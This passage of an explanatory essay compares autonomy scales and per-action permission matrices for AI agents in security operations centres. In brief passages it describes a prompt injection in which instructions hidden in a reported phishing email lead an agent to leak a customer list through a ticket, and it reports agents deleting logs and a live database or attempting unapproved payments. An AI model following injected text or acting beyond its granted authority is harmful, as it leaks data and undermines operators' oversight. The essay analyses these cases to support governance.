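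Two boundaries matter most to Shuja. He calls the step from L2 to L3 the reasoning gap. An L2 system applies logic that somebody wrote or that it learned from past data, whereas an L3 system has to connect evidence in new ways, form hypotheses about what the attacker wants, and recommend actions that no playbook contains. To do this, it needs to understand the organization, distinguish cause from coincidence, and estimate its own uncertainty.

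Shuja describes the step from L3 to L4 as a problem of trust. At L3 people approve high-impact actions, and at L4 the software takes them on its own within set limits. An L4 system therefore needs confidence estimates that match its measured accuracy, limits that its design enforces, a record of each decision, and the ability to recognize cases beyond its competence and pass them to a person. According to Shuja, no system in everyday use had been independently verified as L4 by April 2026.

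SIRP's product, OmniSense, illustrates how this could work. It sorts possible actions by its confidence and their impact. When its confidence is high, the software acts, and if the impact is also high, it notifies people and keeps an audit record. It refers low-confidence cases to a person with its full reasoning, and refuses to act outside its scope. The rule for high-impact actions belongs to L4, because Shuja's own L3 requires a person's approval for them. The design relies heavily on the confidence estimate, and Shuja acknowledges that attackers will target it and that protecting it is still an unsolved problem.

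Shuja also places his own product, OmniSense, and its competitors on the scale. He puts AI assistants from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, SentinelOne and Google at L1, and products from Dropzone AI, Intezer and D3 at L2. He lists OmniSense at L3 as a system designed toward that level, and the only other entry there is Prophet Security, for "aspects of L3". He acknowledges that he based the placements on public descriptions, that nobody has validated them independently, and that OmniSense has no verified L3 status. The scale is still a weak basis for choosing between these products, because its author sells one of them.

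The placements also fit poorly with the lowest-dimension rule, because two of the four dimensions, governance and the human role, depend largely on the SOC that installs the product. The same agent could be at L1 in a SOC with no policies and at L3 in a SOC with good ones, so a public description of the agent is not enough to determine its level.

### Darktrace's division between kinds of AI

Iddya, a product marketing director at Darktrace, describes the company's model as a self-assessment tool that security leaders use to find their current level and choose realistic next steps. It covers risk management and incident response as well as alerts. Darktrace's *The AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* gives a rough estimate that triage will grow from under a quarter of alerts to all of them as a SOC moves up the levels.

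The step from L2 to L3 depends partly on the kind of AI a SOC uses. L2 includes agents built on generative AI, which Iddya considers error-prone and in need of close checking. L3 requires "specialized" AI agent systems that have information about the business and are trusted with particular tasks, and it limits generative AI to uses where errors are acceptable. This distinction favors Darktrace, which sells what it calls Self-Learning AI and combines language models with several other techniques. Under this definition, a SOC that relied entirely on a language model could not easily reach L3, however accurate the model was.

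Iddya says the model reflects nearly 10,000 deployments of Darktrace's products and not "vendor benchmarks". That is a large base of experience, but it comes from the company's own customers. Iddya also insists that outcomes define maturity, yet the levels describe tools and trust and set no required response time or error rate.

 

### What SentinelOne's number grades

In SentinelOne's maturity model, the level measures how advanced the technology is, and software at a higher level can have less authority to act without asking. At Level 1 a rule can already quarantine a machine, while at Level 3 the software's own actions are limited to tickets and repeated logins, and people handle containment.

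A playbook that automatically isolated Capita's laptop would be at Level 1. Level 3 software would have produced a much better account of the attack, perhaps with new detection rules, but it would have left the isolation to a person, and Capita lost 58 hours at that step. A SOC that adopts AI agents would probably keep its old playbooks, so a Level 3 SOC might still isolate laptops automatically, but its level does not show whether it does.

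The other scales have a similar feature. In Stellar Cyber's rule-based SOC, only the second of its five types, a firewall can isolate a suspect machine. Darktrace's L1 consists of automation rules, and its L2 adds AI that people do not yet trust to make good decisions. Shuja separates L2 from L3 mainly by whether the software can reason about new situations. He lists SOAR platforms with added AI at L2, even though a playbook can carry out a drastic action.

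A SOC has good reason to give simple rules more authority than a sophisticated agent, because people can review a rule before it runs. A maturity model can reasonably record which technology a SOC has learned to use, but its levels become misleading when a manager takes them to show what the software is allowed to do alone.

### The objection to the top level

The analyst firm Forrester objected to the idea of an autonomous SOC in October 2022, before generative AI reached most security products. In *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, its analyst Allie Mellen defines an autonomous device as one that can operate "without direct human control". She argues that even physical security has not reached this point, since an estimated 20 million private security guards still work worldwide.

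Much of Mellen's argument is about playbooks. Automation suits simple, repeatable work, but a SOC deals with constantly changing attacks. She describes a playbook for a malicious file that arrived by email. It isolates the machine, checks the file's reputation, deletes the file and the email, and blocks the sender. Each added step narrows the cases the playbook fits. She reports that SOCs struggle to get much value from more than five to ten playbooks, most of which only gather information. A playbook can also do damage without a human check, for example by closing the accounts of a chief executive who has not left the company.

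She argues more broadly that attackers do not follow rules. A computer could beat the world chess champion because both players followed the same fixed rules, but an intruder looks for whatever the software's designers failed to consider. Forrester's *Stop Trying To Take Humans Out Of Security Operations* makes the same point more simply by describing security as a fight between humans. This is a strong reason to keep people who can notice and repair gaps in the defenses, but it does not show that a person has to examine every alert, since attackers also get past SOCs full of people.

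Language models weaken the argument from playbooks, because an agent can choose its steps after an alert arrives. Forrester replies in *Generative AI Will Not Fulfill Your Autonomous SOC Hopes* that a model still needs the organization's data. The model could train continuously on all of that data, but this is expensive and requires the data to be in one place. Or it could query each security tool when a question comes up, but the tools do not work together well enough. Forrester considers both problems unsolved, but better integration could solve them, so this objection may not last as long as the one about attackers.

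Gartner made its objection in the title of a December 2024 report, *Predict 2025: There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC*. According to the summary quoted on Riedel Networks' download page, *Gartner© Report*, people "will always contribute critical skills to the SOC". Gartner therefore advises security leaders to use AI to support their staff rather than replace them completely.

In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Gartner vice president Pete Shoard says he considers complete automation impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. He adds that by the time a team has automated one thing, ten new problems will have appeared. Human analysts are not flawless either, so a SOC that tolerates some of their mistakes has to compare the error rates of people and automation, and the consequences of those errors. The second argument is harder to answer,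 but it mostly shows that a SOC will need people to build and adjust its automation, and they may not be the people who now read alerts.

Shoard is also concerned about automation's effect on the remaining staff. Gartner predicts that 75% of SOC teams will lose some of their basic analysis skills by 2030, though Shoard offers no measurements to support that figure. He expects training to shift from learning on the job toward data entry and building automation, while expertise in analyzing threats concentrates at vendors and outside providers. He advises organizations to decide now which functions people will continue to lead.

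The loss of skills is a bigger problem at the middle levels of an autonomy scale than at the top. If software did everything, a SOC would not need analysts who could take over. At SIRP's L3 and L4, people still approve the most serious actions or handle the exceptions, which are the hardest cases, but they would have less practice than today's analysts get. Gartner's *Top Cybersecurity Trends CISOs Must Act on in 2026* similarly says that leaders who neglect skills will be less able to judge their tools' findings.

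### Agent washing

Gartner is also concerned that buyers cannot trust the labels. "Agent washing" means selling an existing product as an AI agent when it has no substantial ability to act as one. Shuja traces the term to a Gartner press release of June 2025 and cites agent washing as an argument for his scale.

Gartner repeated the warning in its *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026), which rates technologies by how far expectations have run ahead of proven value. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* counts four cautions in the report about "GenAI washing", "AI washing" and "agent washing". Gartner also observes that many features sold as agents are assistants, which help a person inside one product. It puts AI SOC agents at the peak of inflated expectations, with 1% to 5% of the market using them. Dropzone AI sells such agents and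 is an example vendor in the report, so it benefits when buyers distrust products mislabeled as agents.

According to Dropzone AI, Gartner advises buyers to run a rigorous pilot, demand to see how the system reaches its conclusions, and pay no premium until the results improve on their own baseline. In *Innovation Insight: AI SOC Agents*, an October 2025 note republished by the security vendor Sangfor, Gartner's analysts had already called the claimed benefits mostly unproven, recommended one-year subscriptions, and advised against tying a purchase to staff cuts.

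An autonomy scale helps against agent washing only if somebody checks the levels. Shuja assigned his levels from public product descriptions, which agent washing distorts. A vendor could raise its level on such a scale by exaggerating what its agent does, without changing the software. It could also publish its own scale, with boundaries chosen to suit its product.

### The vendors' replies

SentinelOne accepts much of the objection, and thinks a SOC without people is at best many years away. But it replies that Gartner and Forrester are asking the wrong question, and prefers to ask what kind of autonomy is desirable and how much of it is achievable. It defines the autonomous SOC as a journey in which machines take over laborious work and increasingly support human analysts.

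SentinelOne's driving-based scale goes further than this reply suggests. Its Level 5 is a system that works without human oversight, and SentinelOne describes a journey toward that level. It also expects that analysts will no longer be needed for day-to-day operations, so at least one company holds the position Gartner criticizes. In the same article, SentinelOne shares Shoard's concern about skills. It warns that new analysts could be unable to take over in a crisis, just as people who learn to drive only in self-driving cars never develop the reactions an emergency requires. It concludes that people should keep learning to do the work themselves.

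Shuja openly disagrees with Gartner, but he does not defend L5, the top level of his own scale. He includes it for completeness and thinks it may be technically possible, but he argues that it would be wrong to remove human judgment from decisions about privacy, business disruption, proportionate response and acceptable harm to bystanders. He sets L4 as the goal and calls this limit "a design principle".

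Suppose, for example, that a hospital's security software detects ransomware on a server that holds patient records and correctly concludes that isolating the server would stop the ransomware from spreading. Isolating it would also cut off doctors' access to the records while they are treating patients. A more accurate detector would not settle whether the isolation is worth that harm.

People still set policy at L5, which weakens Shuja's argument. The hospital could decide in advance that software must never isolate that server. L4 sends exceptions to a person, who can judge cases the policy did not anticipate, and L5 would remove only that opportunity. His case against L5 therefore depends on how often such cases arise and how badly a general rule handles them.

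His reason also differs from Gartner's in whether better software would weaken it. Every year, better software weakens the objection that full autonomy is impossible because software makes mistakes, but it does not affect the objection that full autonomy is undesirable because some decisions require a person to weigh harms.

### What each side means by "autonomous"

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "autonomous." Gartner's report rejects the idea of a SOC with no humans, as does Chuvakin's *A Brief Guide for Dealing with ‘Humanless SOC’ Idiots*, which he describes as a rant. Mellen defines the word in terms of control, so it can apply to a device as easily as to a department. A playbook that quarantines a machine runs without direct human control, even in a SOC with plenty of people.

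Vendors use "autonomous" in a weaker sense. SentinelOne's journey includes SOCs that still do most of their work by hand, so almost any SOC qualifies. Shuja's "Self-Driving SOC" is L4, where people monitor the software and handle exceptions. Splunk, which sells a SIEM, promises a "trusted autonomous SOC" in *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* and lists human oversight among its essential requirements. Gartner could accept nearly all of this under another name. In a passage quoted in ReversingLabs' *Why GenAI fails at full SOC automation*, it describes gradual automation with mandatory approvals until an organization trusts the software enough to "incrementally increase the level of automation".

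Even with the terms defined, there is still disagreement over whether a person has to check each result. Tines, which sells workflow automation, published Mellen's written answers to questions after its webinar *Is the future of the SOC autonomous?* (2025). Mellen says an analyst must validate everything the AI does, because the analyst is responsible for the actions taken. At L4 on Shuja's scale, software resolves most incidents without anyone validating each one.

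Mellen's later writing allows for some middle ground between these positions. In Forrester's *Your Top Questions On Generative AI, AI Agents, And Agentic Systems*, probably from 2025, she reports that narrow agents have been very successful at resolving false alarms automatically in specific cases. Automatic resolution means that no analyst validated the alert first. She still considers systems of many cooperating agents far from ready. By August 2026, as Vectra AI quotes her, her concern was that it is hard to trust technology that "won't always answer in the same way".

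The practical dispute is therefore about which results a SOC can accept unchecked, and the answer can vary by task. A SOC may sensibly follow Mellen's rule before it disables an executive's account but drop it for duplicate reports of the same phishing email, and a single level for the whole SOC cannot record both decisions.

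## Separate levels for each kind of action

One remedy is to give each kind of action its own level instead of grading whole SOCs and products. The fullest attempt is the Security Autonomy Matrix, which security specialist Lenny Zeltser published in August 2026. It is a table in which a SOC records what its AI agents may do, how independently they may do it, and who is accountable for the result.

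### Why one good record does not cover another

According to *L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, documentation from AiSOC, a project that runs AI agents in SOCs, trust "is earned per-action-class, not per-product". If an agent has searched mailboxes ten thousand times without a complaint, that is good evidence that it can search mailboxes but almost no evidence that it can safely delete messages, because no search could have destroyed anything. A manager who can set only one autonomy level for this agent must either give it too much freedom to delete or make a person approve harmless searches.

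According to Gartner (2026), enterprises commonly control simple agents too tightly, which slows work and drives employees to build their own agents in secret, and control independent agents too loosely, which raises the risk of security failures. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps they noticed only after an incident, but it offers no data to support that figure.

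Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, makes a related objection to AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts AI systems into four scopes. Systems in higher scopes have both more power to change things and more freedom from human approval, but Huang points out that the two can vary independently. One agent might monitor millions of payments day and night on its own but only be able to flag suspicious ones, while another can edit server settings but needs a person to approve each edit.

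Huang therefore proposes a grid of access (read-only, write-only or read/write) against three degrees of independence. He then multiplies an agent's positions on the two axes to get a risk score, which brings back the problem he set out to fix. The payment monitor scores 3 and the agent that needs approval for its edits scores 2, although Huang argues that the monitor is less dangerous.

### Five levels and five classes

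Zeltser adapted his five levels from J3016. They describe when a person checks the software's work:

| Zeltser's level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1, advisory | Recommends and drafts | Carries out every action |
| L2, supervised | Acts after approval | Approves each action beforehand |
| L3, conditional | Acts alone within set limits | Handles exceptions |
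| L4, independent | Acts alone | Audits the actions afterwards |

Zeltser sees the step from L2 to L3 as the biggest jump in authority because the software no longer has to ask permission. By his own definitions, the step increases autonomy rather than authority, since the agent is allowed to take the same actions as before.

A SOC does not assign these levels to an agent as a whole. It assigns them to five classes of action:

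| Class | Examples | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching logs, tickets or mailboxes | Nothing changes, but sensitive data may leak |
| Write | Isolating a laptop, disabling an account, editing a ticket | Someone can reverse it, at a price, after noticing it |
| Send | Emailing an employee or an outside researcher | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Committing money, paid credits or cloud capacity | The agent may use up a budget before anyone looks |
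| Delete | Purging mail, removing a firewall rule | The loss may be permanent |

In a summary for SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message. A SOC could therefore set Read at L4 and Delete at L2. If the SOC later quarantines removed messages so that an administrator can restore them, it could let the agent handle routine removals alone.

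Parasuraman and colleagues had already argued for separate levels in 2000, but their four functions are stages in handling information. Zeltser's classes are closer to the permissions an administrator grants in software.

### Telling a write from a delete

Write and Delete actions both change something, so Zeltser provides a test to separate them. The SOC lists every change an action makes inside the system it acts on, then checks whether the agent could undo each one in that same system, with its existing authority and without a saved copy. The action is a Write if the agent could undo every change, and a Delete otherwise.

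Host isolation is a Write, because the agent can reconnect the laptop with the same security product. Purging a mailbox is a Delete.

The test deliberately excludes backups and quarantines. If a safeguard could change the class, a team could make any dangerous action look mild by adding a way to recover from it. If the backup then failed or the quarantine expired, the SOC would have the wrong class on record. Zeltser records the safeguard separately and lets it justify a higher autonomy level, as with the phishing agent, but the action is still classed as a Delete.

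Some actions belong to two classes. Suppose one command disables a customer's account and emails the customer, and the SOC has set Write at L3 and Send at L2. Zeltser's rule is to use the lower level, so the whole command waits for approval. He applies the same rule to scripts and playbooks, classifying them by their effects. If nobody can predict those effects, the SOC should hold every class the code might touch at L2, and a person should inspect and approve each run.

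### Five decisions about one task

Each row of the matrix covers one workflow, and Zeltser wants a row for every workflow in which the AI's mistakes would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. The SOC names the workflow and records five decisions about it. One of his sample rows, which uses invented values, covers stale firewall rules. A firewall rule allows or blocks a certain kind of network traffic, and rules that nobody needs anymore can leave openings for intruders.

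| Column | What the SOC records | Stale firewall rules |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The task and what starts it | Cleanup of unused rules, on a monthly schedule |
| Autonomy by action class | A level for each class the task involves | Read L4; Write L3, turning off rules unused for 90 days; Delete L2 |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the agent's actions | Network security lead |
| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action | An engineer approves each permanent removal |
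| Residual risk and safeguard | The harm that could still happen and what limits it | The agent could turn off a rule that an application needs, so it always turns a rule off before anyone deletes it, and keeps the old rule |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | What reopens the decision, and when it lapses | The first outage from a cleanup is the signal to lower Write to L2; two clean quarters are grounds for Delete L3; the row expires after six months |

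The agent can search the firewall's records without asking. It can also turn off an unused rule by itself, because anyone can turn the rule back on. Deleting the rule is permanent, so an engineer has to approve it. Zeltser assigns accountability to a role, so the next network security lead takes over the row along with the job. Only that person may raise the agent's levels, no matter how good its record is.

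A SOC decides where to place the gate by comparing the damage a wrong action could do with how quickly somebody could undo it. Zeltser recommends human approval wherever the damage would spread faster than anyone could repair it. Two SOCs could sensibly give the same action different gates, because turning off a rule might inconvenience a few engineers in a test laboratory but could affect customers in a live system.

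Every row has an expiry date. If the accountable person doesn't renew it by then, every level above L2 drops to L2. L2 and lower levels stay the same, because a person already approves or performs those actions. In the firewall row, Read and Write would both drop to L2, and an engineer would have to approve even the agent's searches. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to push the accountable person to renew the row, change it, or stop using the agent for that task.

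This fallback causes little trouble for a monthly cleanup but severely limits an agent that investigates alerts. Such an agent may run dozens of searches per alert, and approving each one would take an analyst about as long as doing the investigation. If the row lapsed on a weekend, the agent would be nearly useless until someone renewed it. A SOC that relies on an agent overnight therefore has to treat the renewal date as an operational deadline.

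### A promotion and a demotion

Suppose the row takes effect on 1 January. The agent runs six monthly cleanups by the end of June, and none of them causes an outage or deletes the wrong rule. After two clean quarters, the network security lead may raise Delete from L2 to L3 when the row comes up for renewal. L3 requires written limits, such as deleting at most ten rules a month and only rules that have already been off for 90 days.

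Suppose one of the rules carries the company's annual January tax filing. By mid-April the rule has gone 90 days without use, so the agent turns it off. Nothing breaks, and after the promotion the agent deletes the rule in August. The following January the filing fails. An engineer rebuilds the rule, which undoes one action. The lead separately lowers Write from L3 to L2, which changes what the agent may do next time. Zeltser stresses the difference between these two steps because a team that only repairs the damage leaves the agent free to cause it again.

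Six successful cleanups could not have exposed a mistake about a rule that the company uses once a year, so the agent was promoted on too short a record for the risk. The lead could solve this by keeping disabled rules for more than a year before anyone deletes them. The row's demotion trigger also covers only Write, so if the lead followed it literally, the agent would need approval to turn a rule off but could still delete one without it.

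A change in the agent's underlying model also reopens the decision, because the agent's level was based on how it performed with the old model. Some vendors update their models without telling customers, so Zeltser advises SOCs to check whether each tool would alert them to a change.

### Awkward cases

Zeltser counts killing a process, or stopping a running program, as a Delete because it erases whatever was in the program's memory, even though the computer can usually start the program again. If an attacker planted the program, that memory may be the only evidence of what it did. Killing a stuck web server is also a Delete, though its memory holds nothing worth keeping. Zeltser therefore gives the same class a high autonomy level in the workflow that restarts stuck services and a low one in the workflow that deals with suspicious programs. In this case the class offers little guidance,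 and the decision depends on what the SOC knows about the workflow.

Quarantining a suspicious file is also a Delete, because the file can be restored only from a saved copy, which the security product discards after some days. By the same strict reading, resetting a stolen password is a Delete because the agent cannot restore the old password, even though there is no reason to restore it.

The test also makes some serious actions look mild. Granting someone access to a folder is a Write because the agent can withdraw the permission, but it cannot take back anything the person has already copied. Zeltser lists that danger in the residual risk column. Closing an alert as harmless is also a Write because the agent can reopen it. The class does not reflect how easily a wrong closure goes unnoticed, so Zeltser relies on weekly sampling to catch such mistakes.

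AiSOC ranks some of the same actions in the opposite order because it sorts them by blast radius, meaning how much disruption a wrong action could cause. Its software may quarantine a file on its own from L2 and kill a process from L3, but it may isolate a machine on its own only at L4, and only if someone has approved that action in advance for that kind of machine. Zeltser's test makes isolation the easiest of the three to delegate because the agent can restore everything it changed, while AiSOC makes it the hardest because isolating a machine can stop somebody's work or take a service offline.

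Each ordering reflects a real downside. Zeltser's matrix also includes disruption, but in the gate column rather than the class, so a SOC that looked only at the classes could conclude that isolating a payment server is minor.

### Other units for a level

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is simpler than Zeltser's, and Zeltser believes Fuller developed it independently. It lists actions that software may take at machine speed, all of them "small and reversible by design". Each has a named approver and a written way to reverse it. Actions on the list run by themselves, and all others wait for a person. The list takes less effort to maintain and is easy to check, but it can't include an action that software may take only up to a limit unless the SOC writes that limit into the action's definition.

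AiSOC gives each customer a tier from L0 to L4, which determines which actions run without approval. At L0, every action needs approval. L1 allows notifications and tickets without approval, L2 adds small containment steps such as quarantining a file, and L3 adds blocking an internet address or resetting a password. L4 adds isolating machines and disabling accounts, but only for combinations of action and target that the customer has listed in advance.

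Before the software acts, it checks for exceptions that the customer has set. A customer can block an action or force it to run automatically at any tier, so a customer at L0 could have software that isolates machines by itself. The project recommends moving toward L3 by forcing one action at a time to run automatically, and reports that most of its customers are at L2 with a few such exceptions. An auditor would need the list of exceptions as well as the tier, and together these are close to Fuller's list. AiSOC also does not assign closing an alert as harmless to any tier.

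Security Risk Advisors (SRA), a company that runs and advises SOCs, assigns levels to types of alert or incident. *AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* (SRA, 2026) defines Level 0 as manual work, Level 1 as SOAR playbooks, and Level 2 as AI that helps analysts investigate. At Level 3 the AI closes false alarms by itself, at Level 4 it carries out response actions after a person approves them, and at Level 5 it does everything within a defined scope. SRA suggests a six-month target of 75% of alerts at Level 2, 30% at Level 3 and 10% at Level 4. These shares add up to more than 100%, so each presumably includes alerts at higher levels.

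Setting a level for each alert type suits a manager who has to plan the work, because analysts already think in terms of phishing reports or suspicious logins. It also lets a SOC measure the gain from each higher level. If Level 2 halves response times and Level 3 cuts them by only 10%, SRA would bring more alert types up to Level 2 before moving any higher.

But SRA orders its levels on the assumption that closing an alert is safer than taking an approved action. It reasons that closing an alert doesn't disrupt the business. Before AI closes alerts, SRA wants weeks or months of reviewed results in which the AI is about as precise as the human analysts. Those results would also need to include enough real attacks to show how often the AI misses one, and SRA does tell SOCs to track missed attacks as well as false alarms.

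Gartner gives each agent one of four levels. A Level 1 agent only reads and answers the person who asked, and a Level 2 agent also recommends actions for people to carry out. A Level 3 agent acts after a person approves each action, and a Level 4 agent acts alone within limits. Each level adds controls to those of the levels below. Level 1 needs little more than restricted data access, user logins and records of use, while Level 4 needs continuous monitoring, fast rollback and circuit breakers, which stop the agent when it crosses a threshold. Gartner's advice is for companies in general, and assigning one level per agent keeps it short. However, an agent that isolates laptops without approval but asks before it purges mail doesn't clearly fit any level, unless the company splits it into two agents.

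In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, co-founder and chief executive of the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels to invite discussion. At Level 0 the AI only informs people, and at Level 1 a person approves each action. At Level 2 the person approves a whole plan and the AI carries it out. At Level 3 the AI acts within set boundaries, and at Level 4 it acts broadly while people watch for problems. A Level 5 system would set its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for companies today.

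Reavis also proposes matching controls to what the agent can do. For payments, this could mean approving each transaction at Level 1, limiting batch size at Level 2, and restricting amounts and vendors at Level 3. He asks whether one system should have different levels for different actions, but worries that this would make the framework unwieldy. Zeltser presents his matrix as an answer to that question. Reavis adds that a business owner could approve a Level 1 system, but a Level 4 system should require an executive to formally accept the risk.

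| Framework | What receives a level | Where a person approves each action | Where software acts without that approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser | Each class of action in a workflow | L2 | L3 and L4 |
| Fuller | No levels; each action is on the list or not | Actions off the list | Actions on the list |
| AiSOC | One customer's installation, with exceptions | L0, and higher tiers for riskier actions | L1 to L4, for a growing set of actions |
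| SRA | A type of alert or incident | Level 4 | Level 3 for closing false alarms, Level 5 for responses |
| Gartner | An agent | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Reavis | An AI system | Level 1 | Level 2 within an approved plan, and Levels 3 to 5 |

### The work of keeping the record

A SOC with 12 workflows and five classes of action could have 60 levels to justify, enforce and renew. Zeltser reduces the number by leaving out workflows where mistakes do little harm, and he suggests starting with two or three rows that describe what the AI already does. He also proposes a default expiry date that matches a review the organization already holds, such as its annual policy review.

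The table can still become a formality if a busy manager renews every row in one afternoon without looking at the logs. Zeltser measures success partly by the number of renewals without evidence and the time between an event that should lower a level and the change in the software. He considers a delay of days tolerable for some actions, but a delay of a quarter means that nobody enforced the decision. These checks add work, which is easier to justify for deletions and isolations than for the many small writes an agent makes in tickets.

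### Tools that cannot keep the levels apart

A level has no effect unless the software enforces it. Zeltser acknowledges that few of the products agents connect to can require approval for one class of action while letting another run without it. Email is a partial exception. Microsoft's Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and change it, and Gmail has a send-only permission, although its broader permissions combine sending with reading.

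The newsletter nextgenoperator describes two cases in which an agent's permissions were wider than its task. The first is an example from joint guidance by security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, in which an agent that installs software updates also deletes firewall logs because its permissions allow it. In the second, by the newsletter's account, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single command. Setting Delete to L2 in a matrix would not have prevented either deletion unless somebody had also removed the permission.

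Zeltser recommends enforcing each level in the product's settings where possible, for example by removing the phishing agent's permission to purge mail and queuing each purge request for approval. Where the product cannot do this, the SOC should add a manual check and record the remaining risk. If a manual check cannot enforce the level either, the SOC should choose a lower level that it can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows should have a separate account for each, because otherwise the highest level granted in any one workflow would in effect apply to all of them.

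Setting a separate level for each kind of action is sound, but a product's permission settings may limit which levels a SOC can choose. If one account can both search and purge mailboxes, and the product cannot hold just the purges for approval, a cautious SOC would have to approve the searches too or keep the agent out of that workflow. Buyers can learn more by asking a vendor which actions its product can hold for approval than by asking for its autonomy level.

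### Harmless steps that add up

Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. arksher, the writer of a newsletter on AI agents, describes an attack in which a manipulated agent carries out "a sequence of individually legitimate actions". Huang considers the most dangerous agents to be those that can both read and write, because they can find a target and then act on it.

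Suppose an attacker reports a phishing email to a SOC and hides instructions for the agent in it. The agent follows them and reads a customer list, which its Read level allows. It then pastes the list into the ticket, which its Write level allows. The ticketing system emails every update to the person who made the report, so the attacker receives the list even though the agent had no permission to send anything.

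Zeltser would limit the agent to reading the data its task requires, which would put the customer list out of reach. When the agent reads outside material, he would hold any class of action whose mistakes could do serious harm at L2 or lower, or else tighten its limits. He also judges an automated step by its effects, so the ticket update, which sends an automatic email, counts as both a Write and a Send, and the lower level applies. This works only if the person who fills in the row knows about the email. Under his rules, no agent may use another to do what it could not do itself.

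None of these rules covers the whole sequence of actions. Even at L2, an analyst may approve the ticket update because it looks reasonable, without seeing why the agent read the customer list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes a simpler case, in which an agent asked to process an approved invoice comes across a subscription renewal, decides that renewing would support the task, and tries to pay. Both payments count as Spend actions. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval at that boundary. A SOC using Zeltser's matrix could do the same by specifying in the L3 limits that the agent may pay only approved invoices.

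At Reavis's Level 2, plan approval, a person approves the agent's whole sequence of actions before any of them run. Zeltser's levels have no equivalent. Plan approval suits containment much better than investigation, because an agent can list in advance the machines it would isolate and the accounts it would disable, but it chooses its investigative queries as it goes.

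## The case against levels and the experiments on human supervision

Zeltser gives each kind of action its own level, which addresses the complaint that one number cannot describe a whole SOC. But some human-factors researchers object to levels altogether, because a level describes how much the machine does, while they argue that the result depends on how well people and machines work together. They developed this argument around drones, aircraft and power plants, before AI SOC agents existed. They claim that people and machines depend on each other rather than substitute for each other, that the division of work shifts during a task, and that a system's level is a poor guide to how its operators will perform. Experiments mostly address the last claim, which is especially important for a SOC that relies on analysts to catch its software's mistakes.

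### The Pentagon advisers who rejected levels

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) gives the bluntest official advice against levels. The board advises the Secretary of Defense independently, and its conclusions are not Department of Defense (DoD) policy. Its task force reviewed many DoD-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", concluded that they did little to help anyone design a system, and recommended that the department stop using levels.

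The task force thought the armed forces were underusing proven automation, such as automatic landing and the automatic return of a drone that loses contact with its base. It objected mainly to treating levels as a development roadmap. Engineers who aim for the next level concentrate on the machine and neglect the people who have to work with it. The system may then do well in expected conditions and badly in unexpected ones. Some new military capabilities also needed more staff and training than the services could sustain. Several SOC scales are roadmaps of this kind. A SOC that sets out to reach Level 3 by next year might buy an agent that investigates alerts without checking whether anyone has time to read its findings.

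The task force also argued that a system can be at several levels at once, because it performs many functions at the same time. A drone may hold its course unaided while its crew controls every movement of the camera.

The task force proposed replacing levels with a framework for examining the whole system of people and machines. Designers would consider people at each rank, since a drone's operator and the mission commander need different help from software. They would let the division of work change with the phase of the mission. They would also state their trade-offs openly, such as the one between efficiency and thoroughness, since efficient software can get stuck following a wrong plan.

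A SOC could plan for ransomware in this way. The analyst needs to see which machines the malware has reached, while the head of incident response needs to know which business services would stop if the SOC isolated those machines. The agent might isolate laptops on its own in the first minutes but leave reconnecting them to people, since Capita reconnected its laptop while the intruder was still on the network. This takes far more work than choosing an autonomy level, and the task force offered its framework as a starting point, not a tested method. The board was also advising system designers, so its argument applies less to a buyer who only wants to know whether a product will act without approval.

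### Working together instead of trading places

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the board's advice and gave it a fuller theoretical basis. The board cites work by co-author David Woods, so the two documents are closer to a single argument than to independent confirmation.

Bradshaw and colleagues point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is the opposite mistake, in which people let a machine act freely in situations it cannot handle.

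A SOC can give an agent too little freedom on one task and too much on another. It might require approval for every laptop isolation, although the agent has been right about laptops for months. It might also let the agent close alerts from a cloud service that nobody has tested it on. Levels such as Zeltser's describe only the agent's freedom to act. To judge whether that freedom is appropriate, the SOC also needs evidence of how well the agent does the task.

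Even a capable agent with the right amount of autonomy can be hard to work with. Woods calls machines that do a great deal but report little about it "strong silent automation." If an agent isolates twelve laptops overnight and records only that each matched a policy, the morning analyst cannot tell whether it stopped an attack or misread a software update.

Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the assumption that software can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. An analyst who investigates an alert has already seen the evidence before deciding on isolation. If an agent investigates, the analyst sees a summary and has to judge the agent's reasoning, which is a different skill. The saved time may not last either. Woods and a co-author describe a "law of stretched systems", under which organizations use every improvement to demand more or faster work. A SOC that halves its investigation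 time will probably investigate more alerts, which will give its analysts more proposals to judge.

Some of their objections concern the scale itself. It isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher"; AiSOC and Zeltser, for example, give opposite rankings.

The argument from dependence is strongest for investigation. Suppose an agent flags a login from Lisbon, the analyst knows that the finance team is at a conference there, and the agent then checks whether the employee's colleagues logged in from the same hotel. The two reach the answer together, and a level that records who did the analysis would leave out how they did it. Bradshaw and colleagues give a similar example from cybersecurity, in which analysts and software agents work together so closely to interpret events that the idea of handing over a task no longer applies.

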